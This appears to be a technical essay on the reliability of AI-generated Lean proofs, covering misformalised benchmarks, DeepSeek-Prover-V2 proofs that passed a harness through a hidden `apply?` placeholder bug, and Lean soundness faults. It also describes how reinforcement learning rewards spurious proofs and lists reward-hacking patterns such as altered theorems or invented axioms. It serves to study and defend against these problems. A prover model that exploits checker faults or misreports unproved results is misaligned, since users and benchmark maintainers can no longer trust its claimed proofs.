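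Rute suspected that contradictory axioms had inflated DeepSeek's score, but nobody in the discussion measured by how much. Zhu gave one example from miniF2F. The problem is to find one power of the fourth root of 11, given the value of another. The Lean version represents the root as 11^(1/4), where 1/4 is natural-number division and therefore equals 0. The root becomes 1, and the hypothesis becomes 1 = 1/5. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used this contradiction to prove the theorem, while Kimina-Prover did not find the contradiction. DeepSeek's proof is valid, unlike some of the model's other recorded successes.

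Zhu thought the model might have learned to exploit such errors during reinforcement learning. The reward would encourage this, but one example isn't enough to tell whether the model habitually looked for contradictions or tried a standard simplification that happened to expose one.

### Scores that are too low and too high

False statements lower a benchmark score because nobody can prove them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults, corrected them by hand, and ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the flawed versions, but DeepSeek-Prover solved 3 of the corrected ones and Kimina-Prover solved 2.

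The provers scored zero on the flawed versions because those versions were unprovable, and they could prove only a few of the corrected ones. If all 20 problems had come from a benchmark of 488, correcting them would have raised DeepSeek's score by 0.6 percentage points. False statements matter more when a prover can solve nearly every solvable problem, because its remaining failures may be due to errors in the benchmark.

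A statement can also be correct but harder to prove than its author intended. Deming Xu reported in the ProverBench discussion that he could not get a DeepSeek model to prove a miniF2F equation with nested fractions. A proof on paper assumes that the denominators aren't zero, but a Lean proof also has to cover the cases where they are. Xu eventually found a proof by splitting into cases.

Weakened statements raise provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that provers did worse on ProofNet#, where people had corrected weakened statements, than on the original ProofNet, but they give no figures for the drop. The same benchmark can also contain faulty statements that lower scores, and the two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are correct.

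### Erdős problem 124

Around May 2023 Thomas Bloom set up a website to collect the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, as Alexeev recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems*. In November 2025 Aristotle, the company Harmonic's prover, found a Lean proof for problem 124, which had been open for nearly 30 years.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, responded that someone who knew the problem should confirm the statement before anyone got excited. Bloom addressed this in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), another thread on the Lean forum, explaining that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem. The harder one is in the original 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, and the easier one is in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. Aristotle had correctly proved the easier version, but its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder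 one. Bloom judged the solution to be at the level of a competition problem and doubted that many people had seriously tried it. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and written it down wrongly.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe this as a misformalisation that went undetected until the AI found a trivial proof. The first-hand accounts suggest that the fault, if there was one, was already in the informal problem. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on it, believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the problem on the website, or rather to a strengthening of it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes him on this, and also quotes Terence Tao, who says that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that the problem without it follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. (Buzzard did have the impression that something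 was wrong with Google DeepMind's formal statement of the problem, so the informal text may not be the whole story.)

Comparing the Lean code with the website would therefore probably not have revealed the difference. Someone had to know the 1996 paper to notice it. Whether premise 2 holds depends on what the user intends, because the proof answered the problem as written but did not settle the 1996 question.

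Problem 480 is a plainer case of misformalisation. Baez, a mathematician, reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof that relied on an error in the formal statement. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the statement required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. In both cases the ease of the proof was a clue that the statement might be wrong. When a suggester quickly proves something people expected to be hard, it makes sense to reread the statement before announcing a result.

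### When a model translates the proof

Mathematicians often want a model to turn an informal proof into a theorem and proof in Lean. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* tests seven models on this task with 744 problems from miniF2F and from MATH-500, a set of competition problems in ordinary language. Two of the models, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, were built for translation. The others are four small Lean provers and the general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro.

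An output counts as fully correct if Lean accepts it and a language model judges that the formal statement and proof both match the informal ones. For premise 2, only the statement matters. On the original miniF2F problems, the judge accepted 82% of Gemini's statements and between 38% and 74% of the other models'. If the judge was right, even Gemini, the best translator, changed the meaning of nearly one statement in five. One of the researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts on statements and agreed with 94.

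The team then altered the informal text in two ways. *Global perturbations* reword the whole theorem and proof without changing the mathematics. Two language models each wrote a free paraphrase and a version in numbered steps, so every problem had five wordings, including the original. On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's share of fully correct outputs rose from 1.2% on the original wording to 12.7% on one of the paraphrases. ProofBridge's share fell from 21.3% to 17.6% on two of them, and Gemini's varied between 17.2% and 22.5%.

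Most of this variation may have little to do with wording. The main experiment used one output per input, but models give different outputs each time, so the team also ran three of the models eight times per input. For ProofBridge on miniF2F, two outputs disagreed on correctness 18.4% of the time when the input text was identical and 20.1% when the wording differed. Across the three models and two datasets, different wording added 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points to the disagreement rate. DeepSeek's jump looks too large to be chance, especially as it did better on all four paraphrases, but it wasn't one of the three models in this test.

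### Changed numbers and silent repairs

*Local perturbations* change a number, a symbol such as ≤, or the justification for one step in the informal text. The change may make the proof wrong. For example, a proof might go from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 16 instead of 2x = 14. A faithful translation keeps the wrong equation, and Lean should reject the step. A translator that writes 2x = 14 has repaired the proof without alerting the user.

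The table shows how often models kept a changed number in miniF2F problems. The percentages cover only outputs where the judge could find either the changed number or the original one.

| Model | Changed in the proof | Changed in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3 | 82.9 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3 | 66.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1 | 58.9 |
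| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| ProofBridge | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| ProofFlow | 32.6 | 52.8 |

When the change was in the proof, every model usually put the original number back. In one MATH-500 problem, the altered text rewrites 4 as 5², and ProofBridge translated this as 4 = 2². Models also often bypassed the changed step. Only 30% of Gemini's outputs for these edits contained either the original or the altered number. In many such cases, the formal proof is a single automatic tactic like `norm_num`, which doesn't write out intermediate values.

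The prompt probably encouraged repairs, since it asked for Lean code that compiles, and a faithful copy of a false equation usually won't compile. The team acknowledges that other prompts might do better. The results for deleted justifications are harder to interpret. On miniF2F, models supplied the missing justification in 57% to 86% of the identifiable cases. The team counts this as unfaithful even if the model used only one short tactic, but someone who wants a finished formal proof would welcome the help.

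A repair inside the proof leaves the theorem unchanged, so premise 2 still holds. But the repair can mislead a mathematician who uses Lean to check their own argument. Lean accepts the model's corrected version, and the mathematician may conclude that the original argument was sound.

Repairs to the statement are worse, because the user then has a proof of a theorem they didn't write. Gemini, which otherwise produced the best statements, restored the original statement in 73% to 86% of the identifiable cases across both datasets. It may have memorized these public problems or inferred what the statement should have been. If the changed number had been a typing mistake, the repair would have produced the intended theorem, but Gemini has no reliable way to distinguish a mistake from an unusual statement that the user means literally.

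### Testing a statement before proving it

An engineer can ask the suggester to prove the negation of a goal as well as the goal. For `plain`, the negation is that some a and b satisfy a − b + b ≠ a, and a = 2, b = 3 proves it. This proof shows that the goal is false, which a time-out would not. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lets a system either prove or disprove each Lean statement in its benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026.

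If the suggester fails to prove both the goal and its negation, the engineer has learned less. Suppose she was 90% sure of the goal, and the suggester proves 33% of true goals and refutes 33% of false ones. Failing on both is then equally likely whether the goal is true or false, so she should still be 90% sure. If it instead refutes 90% of false goals, which is plausible when small counterexamples exist, she should be 98% sure.

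A vacuous theorem is true, so trying to prove its negation does not expose it. The suggester can instead try to derive `False` from the hypotheses alone. The audit's vacuity check does this with `omega` and simplification, which is enough for a < b and b < a but can miss subtler contradictions. An example that satisfies the hypotheses is often more convincing. For `guarded`, the example a = 3 and b = 2 proves that the theorem isn't vacuous, but not that its hypotheses are reasonable. With the hypothesis b = 0, the equation is true and not vacuous, but hardly worth stating.

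Counterexample finders search automatically for values that refute a statement. Isabelle has two well-known ones, Quickcheck and Nitpick, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite as models for their own checks. Quickcheck tries random inputs. Nitpick translates the statement into a simpler logic, then uses a SAT solver (a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical constraints) to look for a finite structure where the statement fails. Lean's richer type system makes such tools harder to build, though a recent tool, Chako, connects Lean to a similar model finder.

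Random testing would refute `plain` almost immediately. If a and b are random numbers from 0 to 10, 55 of the 121 pairs are counterexamples, so the chance that ten random pairs all miss is about 0.2%. Random testing would do badly on the 997 points, because random points in a plane practically never coincide. A useful tester also has to try degenerate inputs such as equal points, zero and the empty set.

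Conventions for writing statements can prevent some faults. In the ProverBench discussion, Joseph Myers, who formalises olympiad problems in Lean, described his convention for division. He adds a hypothesis that the divisor isn't zero if the division is in a hypothesis, and makes the prover also show this if the division is in the conclusion. He leaves these conditions out only where they are obvious.

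### Language models as reviewers

A true theorem with satisfiable hypotheses passes all of these tests, even if it omits half of the original problem. Someone has to compare the theorem with the informal text, though a language model can do an initial check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models 92 problems with known labels and asked about six kinds of error in each, for a total of 552 questions. *Precision* is the share of reported errors that are real, and *recall* is the share of real errors that the model reports.

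| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Gemini Flash, with reasoning | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

These reviewers catch most errors but also report many that don't exist. With Sonnet's reasoning mode, a human has to dismiss more than two false alarms for every real error. The practical burden may be a little lighter, because the prompts told the models to report only the kind of error in question, and flagging a real fault as the wrong kind counted as a false alarm. Such a report is still useful to someone who only wants to know whether a statement needs another look.

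Models had much better precision on a narrower task, deciding whether a warning from the automatic checks was justified. On 55 hand-labelled ProverBench warnings, Gemini 3.0 Flash reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.86. Most of these warnings were justified, though, so DeepSeek-V3 was right 68.5% of the time even though it filtered out almost no warnings, and none that were justified. Gemini was right 83.3% of the time.

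The reviewers were best at spotting wrong definitions and missing or extra conditions. They were worst at the group that includes contradictory hypotheses and mistranslated goals, where even the best model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.18. A tactic can sometimes find a contradiction in a fraction of a second, so it makes sense to run the automatic tests first and use the reviewer for what remains. Reviewing all 92 problems cost $0.48 with the cheapest model and $13.71 with the most expensive.

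## Outputs counted as proofs that prove nothing

Checking that a statement matches the original problem only helps if someone has proved the statement. Premise 3 of the harmlessness argument is that the kernel checked every proof that counts as accepted. But people usually rely on what the editor displays or what a harness records, and both depend on the front end to report correctly what the kernel did. In the spring of 2025, Lean users found three "proofs" by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that had passed DeepSeek's harness although the kernel had never checked them.

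### What DeepSeek reported

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that their 671-billion-parameter model had proved 217 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (88.9%) with up to 8,192 attempts each. They also reported that it had solved 49 of 658 problems from PutnamBench, a harder collection taken from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in the United States and Canada.

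Surprisingly, a much smaller version with 7 billion parameters solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large model had missed, bringing their combined total to 62. It did this in its direct mode, without reasoning. Ren and colleagues discussed the result under the heading of skill discovery by reinforcement learning. They noticed that the small model often used library functions about cardinal numbers (the sizes of sets, including infinite ones), while the large model didn't. They thought this helped it with problems about the sizes of finite sets, and printed two of its proofs in an appendix.

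### Two days on the Lean forum

Jiang (2025) drew attention to the PutnamBench record on 30 April in a Lean users' forum thread titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. The first reactions were mostly admiring. George Tsoukalas, who runs the benchmark's leaderboard, asked DeepSeek for the proofs so he could validate them.

The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs in the appendix used `apply?` and seemed to prove only trivialities. `apply?` is a Lean tactic that searches the library for lemmas that might fit the goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with a placeholder so that the user can carry on working. Jason Rute agreed that something looked wrong, since the proof didn't use most of the theorem's assumptions. Marco Dos Santos then ran one of the proofs through the Kimina team's checking server, which classified it as valid only with a placeholder.

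DeepSeek had also released its miniF2F solutions, 217 for the test problems and 222 for the validation problems. Only one of these 439 files contained `apply?`. The problem, from the validation set, is to show that if n non-negative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. This is true and follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The script included a faulty version of that inequality as an intermediate step and left its proof to `apply?`. The correct inequality for m numbers raises their product to the power 1/m. The script computed 1/m with natural-number division, which gives 0 when m is at least 2, so the step was false as written.

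Auguste Poiroux had checked all the miniF2F solutions that afternoon in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, and had found nothing wrong. His program looked for errors and placeholder warnings, and Lean's messages contained neither for this proof. Outside the forum, InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at Epoch AI, who wrote that the forum discussion suggested the PutnamBench proofs "are nonsense and use an implicit sorry".

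The participants also disagreed about what was to blame. Rute wrote that an AI had probably found and exploited a bug in Lean. Patrick Massot objected that this made the bug sound like a fault in the kernel, when the main problem was a pipeline that never checked whether the kernel had accepted the proof. Thomas Zhu at first thought that several unrelated bugs had coincided. After reproducing the behaviour the next day, he took back much of what he had said and concluded that the model had found a fault in Lean's front end.

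### How Lean hid the gap

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the fault to the way Lean handles placeholders. When a user types `sorry`, Lean warns that the theorem is incomplete. The front end also inserts placeholders automatically after it reports an error, so that it can continue with the rest of the file. A later message that contains one of these automatic placeholders is probably a consequence of the earlier error, so Lean hides it.

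In Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` inserted an automatic placeholder without first reporting an error. This did no harm in most proofs, because Lean still issued its usual warning at the end. But the DeepSeek scripts also contained a type error, which the functions for cardinal numbers could cause. Lean detected this error and stopped processing the theorem, but hid the error message because the message contained the placeholder.

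Since Lean had stopped early, it never sent the theorem to the kernel. It also never added the theorem to the *environment*, the record of everything accepted so far, and never reached the step that warns about placeholders. The result was a theorem with no proof, no error and no warning. (Zhu couldn't reproduce the second PutnamBench proof as printed, because its indentation was wrong, but he thought it relied on the same fault.)

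DeepSeek's harness apparently trusted the lack of messages. Huajian Xin, one of the model's developers, said that the checker for the previous version had relied on Lean's warnings and that the new version probably did the same. A more cautious team could easily have missed the fault too. Forum users tried several standard checks on the invalid theorems in Lean 4.9.0:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
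| Errors and warnings in the editor | None |
| Normal build of the project | Succeeds |
| lean4checker, which runs the contents of the environment through the kernel again | Succeeds |
| Asking Lean which axioms the theorem depends on | Unknown name |
| Rob Lewis's autograder for student homework, which compares a submission with a reference file | Theorem not found |

Rute was therefore right that the editor, the build and the separate re-checking tool, lean4checker, had all missed the fault. Lean4checker missed it because the theorem wasn't in the environment, so there was nothing to re-check. The simplest way to expose the fault is to request the theorem's axioms by name, which takes one line of Lean.

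Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, classified this as a bad user-interface bug but not a soundness bug, because any attempt to use the supposed theorem in a later proof produced an error. That is reassuring for someone building a library, where a missing lemma soon causes trouble, but less so for a benchmark, where no later proof refers to the theorem.

Morrison thought that any AI pipeline should include its own check that the theorem it reports as proved exists. Rute replied that Lean needed to supply robust, easy tools for this, because otherwise people would be too lazy to do it. Both positions are reasonable, though it is hard to blame DeepSeek alone for a fault that a normal build and lean4checker also missed.

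The axiom list can also be wrong. While debugging, Zhu found a separate fault in a newer version of Lean, 4.19.0, which could report that a theorem used no axioms even though its proof contained a placeholder. Lean did show an error in that case, so a normal build would have caught it. Zhu suggested requiring both an error-free build and a clean axiom list, but worried that this was an ad hoc fix and that a future model might find another fault.

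### What changed afterwards

Lean's developers had already fixed the fault in version 4.13.0, apparently without knowing that anyone could exploit it. Zhu then found a related fault in the current release, and the developers fixed it within days.

DeepSeek was still using a version of Lean from the previous summer, and upgrading would have broken some of its existing proofs. When a forum user ran the released miniF2F solutions in Lean 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because the names of library theorems had changed. Developers who want old proofs to keep working therefore have a good reason to stay on an old version, but they also keep its bugs.

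The invalid miniF2F proof was for a validation problem, so the headline test score stayed at 217 out of 244. The validation score fell from 222 to 221, or from 91.0% to 90.6%. The same user checked the axioms of all the released solutions in Lean 4.9.0, and the other 438 passed.

The PutnamBench figures are less certain. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a summary written for the DeepSeek team, found the small model's frequent use of the cardinal-number functions especially suspicious. If all 13 of its extra solutions relied on the fault, the total would fall from 62 to 49. The abstract of *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a later prover, reports that the large model solved 47. This figure may come from Tsoukalas's validation, since DeepSeek had sent him the proofs by 5 May.

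DeepSeek also seems to have revised its explanation of the pattern with `apply?` and cardinal numbers. The original version of its technical report presented the pattern as a skill. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, write that the report links it to a fault in Lean 4.9.0.

### Why training finds such faults

A person would be unlikely to stumble on this combination of errors, and even less likely to submit it as a proof. Reinforcement learning makes both more likely. In each round of training, Ren and colleagues sampled 256 problems and generated 32 scripts for each, 8,192 in total, with the usual rewards of 1 and 0. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each script's reward with those of the other scripts for the same problem and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

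Suppose a hard problem has 32 scripts, none of them a valid proof, and the harness wrongly accepts one. The average reward is 1/32, or about 0.03, so the spurious script's reward is 0.97 above average and the other 31 are 0.03 below. If an easier problem also has 32 scripts, of which 15 are valid, one is spurious and 16 fail, the average is 0.5 and every accepted script's reward is 0.5 above it, whether or not the script is valid.

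The spurious script is reinforced about twice as strongly on the hard problem. GRPO normally also divides the difference between each reward and the group's mean by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives 5.6 on the hard problem and 1.0 on the other. A false acceptance therefore has the most influence on problems where the model produces no valid proof.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each round of training doubles the probability of accepted scripts relative to rejected ones. If 1% of the scripts for the hard problem are spurious and none are valid, then after ten rounds 91% are spurious. If the easier problem starts with 20% valid scripts and 1% spurious ones, both groups grow at the same rate, and after ten rounds about 95% are valid and 5% are spurious. In real training the problems share one set of parameters, so training on spurious scripts for hard problems can also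 make spurious scripts more likely on easy ones.

In Jiang's thread, Rute wondered why the model hadn't used `apply?` far more often, since it could "solve" everything that way. Another user, Leni Aniva, guessed that DeepSeek hadn't trained it for long enough. Another possible reason is that the model also had valid proofs for most miniF2F problems, and these earned just as much reward as spurious ones. On PutnamBench it had few valid proofs, so there were fewer alternatives to the spurious ones.

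Ren and colleagues at DeepSeek trained only on problems that the model could already solve some of the time. This precaution should have limited the damage, because it excludes most problems without valid proofs. However, if the same harness decided which problems were solvable, a problem with only spurious solutions would have passed this filter.

An earlier stage of training had a similar weakness. It repeatedly collected scripts that Lean had apparently verified and trained the next model to imitate them, so a spurious script could enter the training data without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek hasn't published the logs that would show at which stage the habit formed, or whether the training harness had exactly the same fault as the evaluation harness.

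A model can produce such outputs without intending to cheat. In the miniF2F script, the gap was at a misstated version of the inequality that a correct proof would use, so the script reads like an honest attempt that went wrong. A forum user called GasStationManager wrote in reply to Rute's summary that a model trained this way is outputting correct proofs "as far as it is concerned".

### Whether stricter checking during training is enough

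GasStationManager advised developers to use the safest available proof checking during training, even if it is slower, because this is better than discovering a fault after using most of the computing budget. But he doubted that it would be enough. In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), he argued that a model will eventually find any flaw in the checker if it explores enough, so developers would face a constant arms race. Worse, in his view, nobody would be notified when the model succeeded, because a successful exploit looks just like a proof.

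He therefore proposed adding *canaries* to the training problems. A canary is a statement known to be false, so if the harness accepts a proof of one, there is a fault somewhere. Another option is to include both a statement and its negation and check whether the harness accepts proofs of both. This works even if nobody knows which of the two is false.

Suppose 3 of the 256 problems in each round are canaries, which gives 96 scripts per round. If one script in a thousand triggers a fault, the canaries have a 9% chance of revealing it in any one round and a 99% chance within 50 rounds. If only one script in a million triggers it, the chance within 50 rounds is 0.5%. Canaries can detect a fault that the model has started to use regularly, but will probably miss the first time the model finds it. Scripts for canaries must receive no reward, because every accepted script for a false statement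 is spurious and training would otherwise reinforce it.

Rute thought canaries would be harder to use with language models than with traditional provers, because a model may not seriously try to prove something blatantly false. Statements that are false in less obvious ways might work better. GasStationManager himself warned that developers who throw away every model a canary catches may end up with one that exploits the checker only on other problems.

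Rute also disagreed that faults are inevitable. He wanted correctness to depend only on a small, heavily inspected core that checks the proof, its axioms and whether the theorem is still the original one. Training could use a fast version of these checks, while a slower, stricter version could run periodically and on all final results. In his view, DeepSeek had trusted Lean's front end too much, and Lean's re-checking tool hadn't offered the checks DeepSeek needed. He expected such problems to become rare with good common standards, unless a model found a true bug in the kernel.

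Rute's checks would have stopped the fault that DeepSeek's model found, and they take so few resources that there is little excuse for leaving them out. Using canaries as well seems sensible, because they can sometimes reveal a fault in the checks themselves, which the checks can't do, and they need only a few extra problems per round.

GasStationManager also suggested having a second language model read each proof without access to Lean, and training it to report its true confidence that the proof is valid. He tried a simple version with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both identified the `apply?` line in the invalid miniF2F proof as a gap. But Zhu found that o3 also reported several errors that didn't exist, and Opus 4 missed some real ones.

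When GasStationManager gave the two models a valid DeepSeek proof, both rejected it because they couldn't follow a long chain of tactics. When he asked them to check only whether each intermediate statement was true, they approved the steps of both proofs, apparently including the false statement in the invalid proof. The trial covered only a handful of proofs and used models that are now old, but it suggests that a model checking proofs this way is more useful for choosing which to investigate than for deciding which to reward.

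### Changed theorems and added axioms

The DeepSeek scripts left the theorem unchanged but failed to prove it. A whole-proof generator usually writes the entire file, including a copy of the theorem, so it can also fail by changing what is being proved. In May 2025, David Xu listed several ways this could happen in Jiang's thread, such as redefining a symbol so that the theorem means something else.

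Within a year, developers were building defences against this. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report by the LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan, describes a 560-billion-parameter Lean prover trained with checks against reward hacking. The cheating patterns it names are of three kinds:

- **Changes to the theorem.** The file proves a theorem that has different conditions from the given one or doesn't mean the same thing.
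- **Extra assumptions.** The file declares axioms that nobody has verified, including ones the model made up, and derives the theorem from them.
- **Changes to the surroundings.** The theorem itself looks the same, but the model has altered the context in which Lean compiles it.

In all three, the kernel may have checked a complete proof, but the harness should not count it because it proves a different statement or rests on assumptions that weren't part of the problem. Suppose the task is to prove a − b + b = a for natural numbers with b ≤ a. A script that adds the hypothesis b = 0 proves an easier theorem, and one that declares the equation as an axiom assumes the result it was meant to prove.

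The LongCat team catches such changes with a small program that parses the problem and the answer into syntax trees and checks that the relevant parts agree. The check allows different spacing or an added helper lemma, but rejects a hypothesis added to the theorem. The team uses it both when collecting training data and during reinforcement learning, so a script that compiles in Lean but changes the problem doesn't enter the training set.

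A harness needs both a structural comparison and a list of axioms. The comparison wouldn't have caught the DeepSeek fault, because those scripts stated the theorem correctly. The list doesn't reveal an added hypothesis, because a proof of the resulting easier theorem can use only standard axioms. LongCat-Flash-Prover scored 97.1% on the miniF2F test problems and 41.5% on PutnamBench, but we can't tell from these scores how often the checks rejected an output.

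### An audit that changed the ranking

Bodla and Yang's August 2026 study gives the best evidence of how much spurious proofs can distort a result. They tested whether a guided search finds more proofs than repeated sampling. In their search, a model suggests intermediate steps in ordinary language, rates them, and writes complete Lean proofs based on them. The search then concentrates on steps that get high ratings or lead to accepted proofs.

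Bodla and Yang also had Lean list the axioms behind every script that compiled, and removed those that depended on a placeholder. These are the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 659 PutnamBench problems:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

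Between 31% and 44% of the recorded solutions were spurious. With sampling, increasing the number of attempts from 32 to 128 raised the recorded total by five but the total after auditing by only one.

The audit also changed which model looked better. In the runs that used search with 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model had 44 recorded solutions and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B had 36. The audit cut DeepSeek's total to 25 and left Goedel's unchanged.

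At 128 attempts, 43% of the search's solutions were spurious, compared with 44% for sampling. Search produced more spurious solutions in total, but also more valid ones. Search could make the problem worse, since a false acceptance draws more attempts to the same part of the search tree, but the data don't clearly show this. Bodla and Yang don't attribute the spurious solutions to their search procedure, and each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run.

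These experiments used Lean 4.15.0, which no longer has the fault that hid DeepSeek's gaps. This version adds the theorem to the environment and warns that it contains a placeholder. The scripts still passed because, according to Bodla and Yang, the standard scan searches the source text for `sorry`, and the scripts contain `apply?` instead. Fixing Lean didn't remove the habit the model had learned in training, and a different weakness in a different harness let it succeed again.

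### How common the problem is

This behavior seems to be specific to DeepSeek's model. Bodla and Yang applied the same audit to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Kimina prover on four benchmarks, two of them in physics, and found no accepted proof that depended on a placeholder. DeepSeek's model produced such proofs only on PutnamBench. It sometimes wrote similar scripts for miniF2F test problems and physics problems, but none both compiled and depended on a placeholder.

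The audit might have missed other kinds of faults, because a list of axioms doesn't show whether a script has changed the theorem. But it covered every script that compiled, and it would have caught placeholders hidden in other ways, as long as they appeared in Lean's axiom list.

General-purpose models may also be less prone to this than one might fear. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in which the model had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and then prove the conclusion. A model could easily have cheated by choosing axioms that made the proof trivial. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, but the paper found no evidence of systematic gaming when the model did the translation and the proof together. This result concerns faithful translation rather than hidden placeholders, so it is only indirect evidence here.

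The most reassuring figures come from *ProofGate*, in which Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 released miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. They checked each proof with the library version its team had used. None contained a placeholder. All the DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the Kimina proofs used only the standard axioms. The other 11 also relied on compiled code, so trusting them also means trusting Lean's compiler. GasStationManager had found 11 such proofs among Kimina's solutions a year earlier.

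Lean users had found an invalid miniF2F proof in DeepSeek's release, but ProofGate reported a clean result, probably because the two audits covered different versions. The original release contained 439 proofs, and ProofGate counted 438. DeepSeek had probably withdrawn the invalid proof by then, though the audit may instead have left it out because Lean couldn't find the theorem. In either case, the result agrees with the check from May 2025, in which 438 proofs passed and one failed.

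The 635 proofs contained no placeholders, but they were successes that the developers had chosen to publish, and Lean users had already searched the DeepSeek files for placeholders. They therefore don't show that provers almost never produce them. Bodla and Yang's 31% to 44% applies to fresh output from a model already known to produce them, on problems that are mostly too hard for it. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often an unfamiliar prover would produce placeholders on new problems.

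ProofGate also found that a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. An automatic comparison of the formal and informal statements flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test items as mismatched. Yang and colleagues could not audit Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs because the "released proofs" were the benchmark's own problem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

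## When the compiler or the kernel is wrong

A clean build and a clean list of axioms show that the kernel accepted a complete proof. Premise 4 of the harmlessness argument is that whatever the kernel accepts follows from the axioms. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models showed several times that this premise was false for the Lean releases then in use.

A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a checker accept a false statement. If that statement is `False`, every other statement follows in one step:

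```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

Any other false theorem can also be used to prove `False`. Lean defines "not P" as "P implies `False`", so someone who gets 2 + 2 = 5 accepted can combine it with the ordinary proof that 2 + 2 ≠ 5 to obtain `False`. They can then prove any statement, including that a buggy program is secure.

When a kernel has a soundness bug, any proof in the library that doesn't use the faulty step is still valid, and it will pass again once the kernel is repaired. Soundness bugs matter mostly for proofs from a source that might have used one.

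### Fermat's Last Theorem by way of the compiler

Some goals, such as proving that 1,000,003 is prime, need only a calculation. Lean has two tactics for them. With `decide`, the kernel evaluates the test itself, which is slow because it works through expressions of the logic step by step. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the test to machine code and runs it. If the result is "true", Lean adds it as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without checking the calculation. The trusted base then includes the compiler and the *runtime*, the low-level code that handles strings, numbers and memory in compiled programs.

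Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September 2026, shows how this can go wrong. The security company was testing a new way of reviewing code with GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, when it found a fault in the function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proves that the piece is empty, `native_decide` proves that it isn't, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the contradiction. Lean's editor displayed its usual blue check marks beside the result.

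The kernel correctly checked a derivation from a false axiom. That axiom appears when a user asks Lean which axioms the theorem depends on. The list has four entries. Three are the standard axioms that propositions implying each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that related elements become equal in a quotient. The fourth is the false one, and its name contains `native_decide`. A harness that accepts only the three standard axioms would reject this proof, along with the 11 Kimina proofs that relied on compiled code. Those proofs were open to such a fault, though nobody has claimed that they used one.

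A developer proposed a fix for the part that read memory it shouldn't about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported the problem, and the Lean team merged it within roughly three hours of the report. The disagreement between the definition and the compiled code took five days to fix. All stable releases up to 4.33.1 have the fault.

There is also a real formalisation of the theorem, which Anthropic reports its Claude models produced in about 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,511 theorems. It uses only the three standard axioms and has passed two external checkers. An editor would show the same check marks for the real proof and the joke.

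### Five ways to prove False in Lean

A fault in the kernel itself is worse, because it doesn't show up in the axiom list. Outside researchers reported five faults that could each lead to a proof of `False`, and Lean's developers published fixes for them between July and September 2026. Four of the faults were in the kernel, and the fifth was in the runtime it runs on.

Another program might have caught them, depending on which one was used. Nanoda is a separate kernel for Lean, written in Rust by Chris Bailey, and lean4lean is one written in Lean. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend Comparator, which checks the finished proof in a separate process from the one that produced it.

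| Fault | Found by | First release with the fix | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden value could contain an undefined variable | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.32.1, 22 July | Comparator unaffected |
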